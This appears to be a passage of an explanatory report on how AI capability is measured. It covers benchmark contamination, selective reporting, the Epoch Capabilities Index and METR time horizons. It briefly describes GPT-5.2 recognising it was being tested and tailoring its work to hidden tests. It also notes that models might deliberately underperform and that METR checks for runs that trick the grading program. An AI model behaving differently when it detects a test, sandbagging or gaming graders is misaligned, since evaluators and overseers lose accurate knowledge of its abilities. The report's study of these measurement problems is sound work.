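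Eighty-two of the problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If none of the 82 can be solved from its description, a model with no inside knowledge can score at most about 84%. The leading models were already close to that score.

Some models had learned about the test's problems during training. The software projects and the human repairs are public, and developers train models on large amounts of public code. The presence of a test's questions or answers in training data is called contamination. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called edit_only, which the problem's description didn't call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the release notes of a later version of the software.

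Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. This is only a rough measure of contamination, because lucky guesses may explain some of the 31, and contamination may also have helped on fair problems.

OpenAI then checked whether other companies' models had the same advantage. It had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem, to draw out details they could only have memorised. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's reference number. The experiment shows that the models had seen test material, but not how many points this added to each model's score.

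Access to a test doesn't always raise scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. If OpenAI had trained on the visible problems, one would expect the model to do better on those. The difference isn't statistically significant, and with so few problems the comparison could easily miss a modest effect.

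### Training towards the test

A developer can also raise a score by giving a model extensive practice on questions that are similar to the test's but not taken from it. Two models in Epoch AI's GSM8K data may illustrate this. Falcon-40B, released in March 2023, and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, released in September 2024, have almost the same overall capability on the ECI, at 104.4 and 104.2. The older model scored 25% on GSM8K and the newer one 66%.

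Those 41 points may not all come from practice aimed at the test. The newer model is a programming specialist, and its training may have made it better at mathematics in general. Contamination could also have contributed. Whatever the causes, a given GSM8K score corresponded to less overall capability in the newer model than in the older one. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that something similar happens widely as developers repeatedly tune their models against the same fixed tests, though the study's data can't establish the cause.

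### Choosing which score to report

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. The following April, Epoch AI tested the released model and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that both the model and the test may have changed between the two results. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI may have let the model compute for longer or run it with more powerful supporting software, and that OpenAI used 180 problems while Epoch AI used 290. Such a gap can arise without dishonesty, because a developer has many reasonable ways to run a test and an interest in publishing the best result.

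A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect on GPT-5.6 of two settings, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning available and one that condenses long histories. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of software. With the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, it scored 54.8% at its "high" reasoning setting and 62.7% at its maximum. With software that preserves the reasoning, it scored 99.9% at the "high" setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score and described the benchmark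 as saturated.

Both results are genuine. The standard software treats every company's model alike, while the alternative is closer to how people use the model. But the choice between them changes the score by 45 points at the same reasoning setting, so a long series would need a fixed rule for choosing that also makes sense for future models.

### Models that recognise a test

While working on the edit_only problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." It had inferred that an automatic grader would score its work, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and it produced what the grader checked for. Programmers fixing real bugs usually have no hidden tests, so the model might behave differently for them.

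Evaluation awareness raised the score in this case, but it could also lower scores if a model deliberately underperformed. Climatologists can correct for the heat a ship's engine room adds to sea temperature readings because they have other readings of the same sea. To correct a benchmark score in the same way, researchers would need to observe the model on equivalent work that it didn't identify as a test, which becomes harder to arrange as models get better at spotting tests.

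A developer who trains on a benchmark's questions can raise the score with little change in ability. People respond to climate measurements too, but if a government cuts emissions because of the Keeling curve, the instruments record a real change in the air.

Old climate readings are also easier to correct than old benchmark scores. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. For one, it could regrade the stored answers, much as NOAA recalculated its old carbon dioxide values. The other problem's question was wrong, so Epoch AI had to rerun the models, and it reran only those that had scored above 10%.

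### Harder and private tests

People can make a benchmark informative again for a while by writing harder questions and keeping them secret. When FrontierMath began in November 2024, the best models were getting similar scores on older mathematics tests, but they solved less than 2% of FrontierMath. According to 量子位, the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might need several years to solve the hardest problems then in the set. When Epoch AI added Tier 4, it suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

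| Repair | Introduced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, with unfair problems removed | August 2024 | OpenAI abandoned it after 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, with harder problems | July 2025 | Saturated after 14 months |
| Tier 4 with errors corrected | June 2026 | Saturated after 3 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, with games in place of static puzzles | March 2026 | 99.9% after 6 months, with reasoning preserved |

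Keeping a benchmark private protects against leaked answers, but it can't stop models from improving. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four in their sample were private. ARC-AGI-2 has a private set of puzzles for an annual competition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on this set rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

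Harder questions raise the difficulty D, which doesn't appear in the formula for T. A harder test therefore becomes useful later but stays useful no longer than an easier one with the same slope.

A test lasts longer if its questions span a wider range of difficulty, because that lowers the slope α. Halving α from 0.15 to 0.075 extends the test's useful life from 2.1 years to 4.2, but makes the test less precise. In the middle of the curve, a year's progress would move the score by about 26 percentage points instead of 52, so the test would need more questions to detect the same improvement. A test that stayed useful for 20 years at the current pace of progress would need questions covering 280 points on the ECI, more than eleven times the distance between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5. Many of those questions would be far too hard for any present model, and perhaps for the people writing the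 answer key.

A benchmark can avoid the problems of an answer key by using questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The test therefore needs no answer key, which could contain errors, and no solutions were known when it began, so none could have leaked by then. Each model gets the same budget of $300 per problem, which also limits selective reporting.

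The choice of problems depends on Bloom's judgement of what is significant and difficult, which Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* calls highly subjective. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none, so the test can't yet rank those four. The test will also lose its protection against leaks as it is used, because developers can train later models on any published solution.

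## Can a composite index join short-lived benchmarks into one record?

Ho and colleagues joined benchmarks much as a weather service joins the records of an old and a new thermometer, using models tested on more than one benchmark as the overlap. A chain of these overlaps can put models from 2023 and 2026 on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind funded the original research and some of its staff took part, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product.

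### Linking two tests through a shared model

In the logistic formula, a model's log-odds equal α(C − D), or slope times capability minus difficulty. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and three models have these scores:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | not taken |
| B | 95% | 20% |
| C | not taken | 60% |

On test 1, A's odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1 and B's are 19 to 1. On test 2, B's odds are 0.25 to 1 and C's are 1.5 to 1. The difficulty of each test cancels out when one model's log-odds are subtracted from another's, which leaves the differences in capability:

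B − A = ln(19 / 4) = 1.56

C − B = ln(1.5 / 0.25) = 1.79

C − A = 1.56 + 1.79 = 3.35

So C stands 3.35 units above A, although they share no test. But if B had scored 93% on test 1, the gap would be 2.99, and if B had scored 97%, it would be 3.88. On a 100-question test, each of those scores is only two questions away from B's 95%. Lowering C's score from 60% to 58% would change the gap by only 0.08. Errors in the answer key can also change the result. If 3% of the answers in test 1's key were wrong, so that no model could score above 97%, measuring A and B against that lower ceiling would widen the gap to 4.10.

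Weather services need only the offset between two thermometers, because both give readings in degrees. Benchmarks have different slopes, so researchers also have to convert between units. If test 2 had a slope of 2, the gap between B and C would be 0.90 instead of 1.79. To compare the slopes, researchers need at least two models that have taken both tests. If the two models differ by 1 in log-odds on test 1 and by 2 on test 2, test 2 is twice as steep. Errors also build up along a chain. If nine links each had an independent error of 0.3 units, the error over the whole chain would be about 0.9.

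Real links can be as weak as the one through B. In the data Epoch AI released around the index's launch in 2025, only five models have scores on both GSM8K, the school-level arithmetic test, and OTIS Mock AIME, the mock competition paper. The last column below shows how many ECI points harder than GSM8K the mock paper would be, judging from each model alone. It uses the rough slopes calculated earlier, 0.16 for GSM8K and 0.25 for the mock paper.

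| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | Implied gap in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | 34 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 90% | 1% | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 25 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 3% | 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) | 82% | 4% | 22 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by more than 11 points, or about ten months of progress at the frontier. None of the five models scored between 10% and 90% on both tests. The index doesn't depend on these five models alone, because other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty also link the two tests. With all the data included, models score about 50% on GSM8K at an ECI of around 111 and on the mock paper at around 138, a gap of 27 points.

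### Fitting all the scores at once

Ho and colleagues estimated every capability, difficulty and slope together, rather than picking out a chain of links by hand. They used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. There were 253 unknowns (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, less two values they set by convention). They fitted these by least squares, minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

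Epoch AI replaced this procedure with a Bayesian one on 4 November 2026, in a report by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A Bayesian fit yields many plausible sets of values instead of a single best set. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model's ECI is the average across these sets, and the published range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not a model's release date or the computing power behind it, so any upward trend comes from the scores.

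The new method also allows for noise in the scores. Epoch AI assumes that a score s varies around its expected value with this standard deviation, where σ is the benchmark's noise level at a score of 50%:

standard deviation = 2σ√(s(1 − s))

Dividing this by the steepness of the logistic curve, αs(1 − s), gives the approximate error in capability that comes from a single score:

error in C ≈ 2σ / (α√(s(1 − s)))

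At a score of 95%, the error is 2.3 times as large as at 50%, and at 99% it is five times as large. Scores near the ceiling therefore carry much less weight, which partly addresses the worry about B's 95%. Epoch AI has also tightened its rule for including a model, from any four benchmark scores to at least four between 10% and 90%. Neither of the March 2023 GPT-4 scores in the table above would count towards the four.

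As with the original scale, the fit leaves the zero and the size of the unit open. Epoch AI settles both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C(Sonnet)) / (C(GPT-5) − C(Sonnet))

These models scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the scale that Ho and colleagues used, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points. The March 2023 GPT-4 scored 1.60 on the same scale, which converts to 125.0 ECI points, close to the 126.2 that Epoch AI listed in September 2026. The forecast of 4.4 for October 2028 converts to about 192.

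Epoch AI fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so neither has a margin of error. Every other model's range shows the uncertainty in its distance from those two, just as the range for a year's temperature depends on the reference period. The 90% range is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores very close to GPT-5, and 17.8 points wide for LLaMA-7B, which scores far below both fixed models.

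### What the series shows

These are some of the models that set records, from the table that Epoch AI compiled on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
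| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The slope of 14 points a year starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Among models without this training, the best scores rose by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025.

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The trend line from September had predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1, so the score fell just inside the range. The comparison is slightly inexact because Epoch AI changed its statistical method between the two dates.

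Small leads mean very little on this scale. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 points to 160, but the two models' score ranges overlap almost entirely.

An ECI value has no meaning by itself, and Epoch AI suggests translating it back into expected benchmark scores. For example, WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should therefore improve from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. If ECI rose 14 points a year, scores would take almost four years to go from 10% to 90% on WeirdML and about a year and a half on ARC-AGI.

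It is harder to say how the scale relates to useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### How well the model fits

Ho and colleagues found that their formula accounted for 86% of the variation in real benchmark scores across all the data, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points per score. The share was lower for individual benchmarks, averaging 71% on those with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40.

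They also tested how much the results depended on their choices. In 100 trials that each left out a random selection of benchmarks, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when all benchmarks were included, and 95% of the trials fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to set the scale made little difference. Lowering the minimum number of scores per model produced more outliers but changed the overall results little.

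A further check compared the index's capability scores with outside data, METR's estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is predicted to complete with 50% probability. A linear fit between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85% of the variation. The median was 62% among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison.

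Benchmarks that developers train towards are a harder problem, because inflated scores inflate the index. Ho and colleagues estimated capability twice, once from recent benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported in its own publications and once from recent benchmarks that none had. The reported group gave estimates 0.12 units higher, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result may be chance. But with only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate amount of gaming, and reporting a score doesn't show that a developer trained for the benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers' tuning can lead the index to overestimate some models. To limit selective reporting, it runs some benchmarks itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards,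 which publish both favourable and unfavourable results.

In their most revealing check, Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about equally well. But in the example with A, B and C, the logistic curve puts B 47% of the way from A to C, while the straight line puts it only 27% of the way, because A and B are 15 points apart on test 1 and B and C are 40 points apart on test 2. Most models in the real index have taken several tests, which should reduce such differences but may not remove them.

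Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on its index should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals between scores depend on modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ. The straight-line result supports this objection, because the scores so far don't give a strong reason to prefer one curve to the other.

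### Thin data at both ends

The index is most reliable between 2023 and the recent past. Ho and colleagues left models from before 2023 out of their main analysis because few of them had scores on enough shared benchmarks. When they added about 100 earlier scores, the estimated rate of progress fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. The longer series also put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0 unit and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at only about 0.6, although many users had the impression that the earlier step was larger. The releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later step feel smaller, or the early estimates may be poor. Epoch AI has since extended the index back to December 2021, and it advises caution with anything before 2023.

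The newest benchmarks are so hard that most scores are near zero, on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. If so, the first models to do well on one may be rated too highly until more scores bring down the estimate of its difficulty.

Since launching the index, Epoch AI has added models faster than benchmarks. The index began with 147 models and 39 benchmarks, and by June 2026 it ranked 198 models. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo* gives the number of benchmarks as over 42, while the *Overview* gives 41. More models help to make the estimates for existing benchmarks more precise, but only new and harder benchmarks can extend the scale upwards.

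### Past values that change

Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a new score for one model can alter the value of another. Suppose later results show that test 2 in the example has a slope of 1.2 instead of 1. The gap between B and C then shrinks from 1.79 to 1.49, and C's lead over A falls from 3.35 to 3.05, though nobody has retested any of the three. The table below compares values at launch, values from an Epoch AI dataset whose newest model dates from December 2025, and the September 2026 values:

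| Model | Launch | Around December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 91.4 | 96.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 95.0 | 89.9 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 146.8 | 147.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.4 | 146.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 152.0 | 153.3 |

Between December and September, GPT-5.2 went from two points behind Gemini 3 Pro to slightly ahead of it. LLaMA-7B lost more than four points and then regained them. But all the September values lie within the 90% ranges that Epoch AI gave in the earlier dataset. By contrast, the successor to the HadCRUT4 temperature record lies outside HadCRUT4's 95% range for the twenty-first century.

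Part of the change after launch came from a new rule. Epoch AI originally scored each model's settings separately. GPT-5 got 150.0 with medium reasoning and 149.6 with high, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 142.5 with a large reasoning allowance and 138.1 without it. Aigazine reports that the index now uses each model's best result across all settings. This is simpler to read and avoids treating one model as several. It also moved one of the scale's two fixed points, because the 150 at launch belonged to GPT-5 at its medium setting.

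Taking the best of several results biases the score upward. If four settings are equally good and each score has a random error of 3 points, the highest of the four will be about 3 points too high on average. If developers offered more settings over time, the bias would grow, and the increase would look like progress.

The temperature record is also revised, so revisions alone don't disqualify a record, but they don't change the size of a degree. ECI defines its unit by the distance between two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If new data increased the estimated distance between them by 6%, every other distance would look about 6% smaller, and a rate of 14 points a year would become 13.2. Epoch AI therefore has good reason to emphasise comparisons within the series. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between two rates in the same version of the index, but a rate from last year's version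 may not match this year's.

### One ability or several

The case for a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Benchmarks agree partly because their results span years of model releases. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period will agree even if they measure quite different skills. In the same way, children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age.

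Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for what a single number leaves out. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation among models. The main component gave positive weights to a wide range of benchmarks and accounted for about half the variation. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated them from similar models, which may have made the data look somewhat more orderly than they are.

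A weaker component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models at one end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five at the other were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in individual scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

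Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything they do, or many separate abilities that rise together because developers pay for training in all of them at once. The benchmark scores would look much alike in both cases. If there is one underlying ability, any broad selection of benchmarks should give a similar trend, but if there are many, ECI is closer to a consumer price index, and its trend depends on which benchmarks it includes. For instance, if developers stopped investing in mathematics, the index would slow by an amount that depended on how many of its benchmarks were mathematical.

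Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't also become exceptional at mathematics. A new benchmark on an unusual task could help settle whether abilities are separate by showing whether its scores track the main component. But it is hard to know which tasks are unusual for a model without knowing what was in its training data.

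A single number fits less well when people are placed on the same scale as models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and hardly better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking can reproduce both results. A 2026 extension of the index rates each model and each group of people on four abilities, which roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores considerably better than a single ability does.

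The four-ability version needs more data than anyone has. Only 6% of its table of scores was filled, and repeated runs gave different answers until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as able as non-experts and that newer models in a family tend to be better than older ones. Even then, four out of ten runs placed the human groups and 18 mostly small or old models differently. The ability based on older question-answering tests can't be measured for current frontier models, because they have no scores on the tests that best define it.

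Epoch AI itself takes a less ambitious approach, publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, scaled to match the general one. A model with a general ECI of 155 might score 160 in mathematics, meaning it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. These indices show where a model is relatively strong or weak, but each uses fewer benchmarks, so its record is harder to continue when one of them saturates.

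### Anthropic's version

Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, known as AECI. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added its own benchmarks. AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so values on the two indices aren't directly comparable.

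Using the same formula, or even the same two fixed points, wouldn't solve this. Suppose both indices put GPT-5 at 150, but the gap between GPT-5 and a newer model is 15% larger on Anthropic's internal tests than on the public ones. If the newer model scored 170 on ECI, it would score 173 on AECI. A reader who saw only the scores might mistake the difference for three points of progress. The usual remedy would be to run many more models on both sets of tests, but only Anthropic can run its private tests.

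Even within AECI, the slope depends on the choice of models. METR used the index in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic and found a steeper trend than Anthropic had reported in its system card, the document that reports a model's test results. Globaia attributes the difference mainly to newer, unreleased models in METR's data.

### An index that resets

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, calculates its Intelligence Index more simply, as a weighted average of benchmark scores. It runs the benchmarks itself, so it doesn't need to fill gaps or estimate difficulties. Within one version of the index, a model's value doesn't change when a new model comes out. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the index consisted of ten tests by mid-2026.

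The drawback is that scores can fall when Artificial Analysis replaces saturated tests with harder ones. Suppose a model scores 90%, 80% and 40% on three equally weighted tests, for an average of 70. If a new test on which the model scores 15% replaces the easiest one, its average drops to 45. A better model that scores 85%, 50% and 30% on the new set averages 55, which looks worse than the old model's original 70. Something like this happened to the actual index, whose top score was 69 in August 2025. In July 2026, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Claude Opus 5 led with 61.

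Consistent testing is harder when one model can answer for another. Claude Fable 5 declined some requests under Anthropic's safety policies, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place. Artificial Analysis recorded this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Evaluators had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the combination customers would get, and the choice would affect the score of what looks like one model.

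An independent replay used archived leaderboards to join four versions of the Artificial Analysis index into one series with item response theory, the method behind ECI. It keeps old models' values fixed, uses them to estimate each new test's difficulty, and then places new models on the same scale. The resulting series has no ceiling and rises from 530 for GPT-4 Turbo to 1,571 for GPT-5 and 1,900 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

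Because past values are frozen, adding a benchmark never changes them, so their stability is not evidence that they are right. A better test measured old models again using only a new set of benchmarks, and the results were within about 1% of the original values. By comparison, one version change had moved the published averages by about 30%.

Freezing makes early mistakes permanent, and the links carry them into every later value. NOAA instead recalculated its old carbon dioxide measurements. An AI index could do both by keeping each published version available while revising the current one.

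Either way, the series can continue only while the best models still score below the middle of the scale on some tests. The replay's rule requires at least three such tests at any time, but Artificial Analysis had two in summer 2026.

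## Can the length of tasks AI completes serve as a lasting unit?

A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little until someone translates it back into test scores. METR instead measures its time horizon in minutes and hours, because it rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR can also get around the linking problem this way, since it can add a new task by timing people on it, without finding models that have informative scores on both old and new tasks.

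### From timed people to a 50% point

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours and a fourth gives up, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours.

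People typically make about four attempts at each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the 228 tasks in the collection METR used until mid-2026, METR relied on an expert's figure for the time because too few people succeeded or their times were unusable for some other reason.

The AI model then attempts the same tasks, using tools that METR provides through supporting software. METR chooses this software by trying the model on a small, separate set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. (METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives eight as the typical number.) A program marks each run as a success or failure, and reviewers check any run in which the model may have tricked the program.

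METR fits a logistic curve to these results, with the logarithm of human time along the bottom:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ H − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, H is the 50% time horizon, and β is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. METR chooses H and β to fit the successes and failures as closely as possible. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

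Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. The curve gives these chances of success:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than 4 hours, or about 48 minutes. The same model therefore has a horizon of 4 hours or about 48 minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be.

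### What the number doesn't mean

A 4-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A long series of short jobs doesn't count as a long task. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one.

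A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one of them also depends on something besides length. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If the fitted curve described every task equally well, a model's repeated attempts at a task should all have had the same outcome about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time.

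### From seven months to the 16-hour limit

METR published its first results in March 2025. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, it timed people on 170 tasks lasting from a couple of seconds to eight hours, paid them extra for speed or success, and gave the tasks to twelve language models. The models dated from 2019 onwards, and *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR then estimated that the length of tasks AI completes was doubling every seven months, or slightly more than tripling each year.

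The exponential growth in horizons comes from the results and is not built into METR's method. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR uses a model's release date only to place the model on the chart.

The best models soon approached the end of the scale. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR responded with a larger collection, Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and dropped some faulty ones. It contains 228 tasks from 79 families, and the longest take people about 30 hours.

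In March 2026, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this collection, too, was nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the ends of that range are more than a year of progress apart. Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the 12 hours literally, because the collection has few very long tasks and the human times for those are more often guesses.

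In May 2026, METR estimated a task length of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used.

The range widens because METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. For a model with a horizon of ten minutes, hundreds of results lie on either side. For a model that solves most of the tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks and on the slope METR has estimated from shorter ones. Although a time horizon has no upper limit in principle, the set of tasks limits how long a horizon METR can measure.

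### METR's November 2026 update

METR's next set of results came out on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assesses public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development (R&D), and concludes that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. On tasks with checkable answers, the length AI can complete kept growing. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that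 take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week would be two and a half times the level at which METR had called its measurements unreliable in May.

The results were much weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies, welcomed the more creative tests and said the models' shortcomings on open-ended work didn't surprise him.

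One likely cause is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which is easy to provide when a computer can run a program or check a proof, but hard when success is ill-defined or takes years to become clear, as in choosing a new research direction.

These results show a limit to measuring AI capability in hours. A person might take two weeks to design a good test of AI systems, so a model that never produces a useful one is counted as failing a two-week task. But if the same model can write a program that would take a person two weeks, and can't judge an argument that a person could judge in ten minutes, then length isn't what makes the task hard.

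In the update, Kinniment and colleagues also publish the METR Capability Index (MCI), a capability scale, alongside the time horizons. The relationship between human time and difficulty helps explain why having both is useful.

### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This treats each doubling of the time a task takes humans as an equal increase in difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 models.

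They kept the logistic curve but replaced log₂ t with a flexible function f, which could bend in any way that the data suggested as long as it never went down:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

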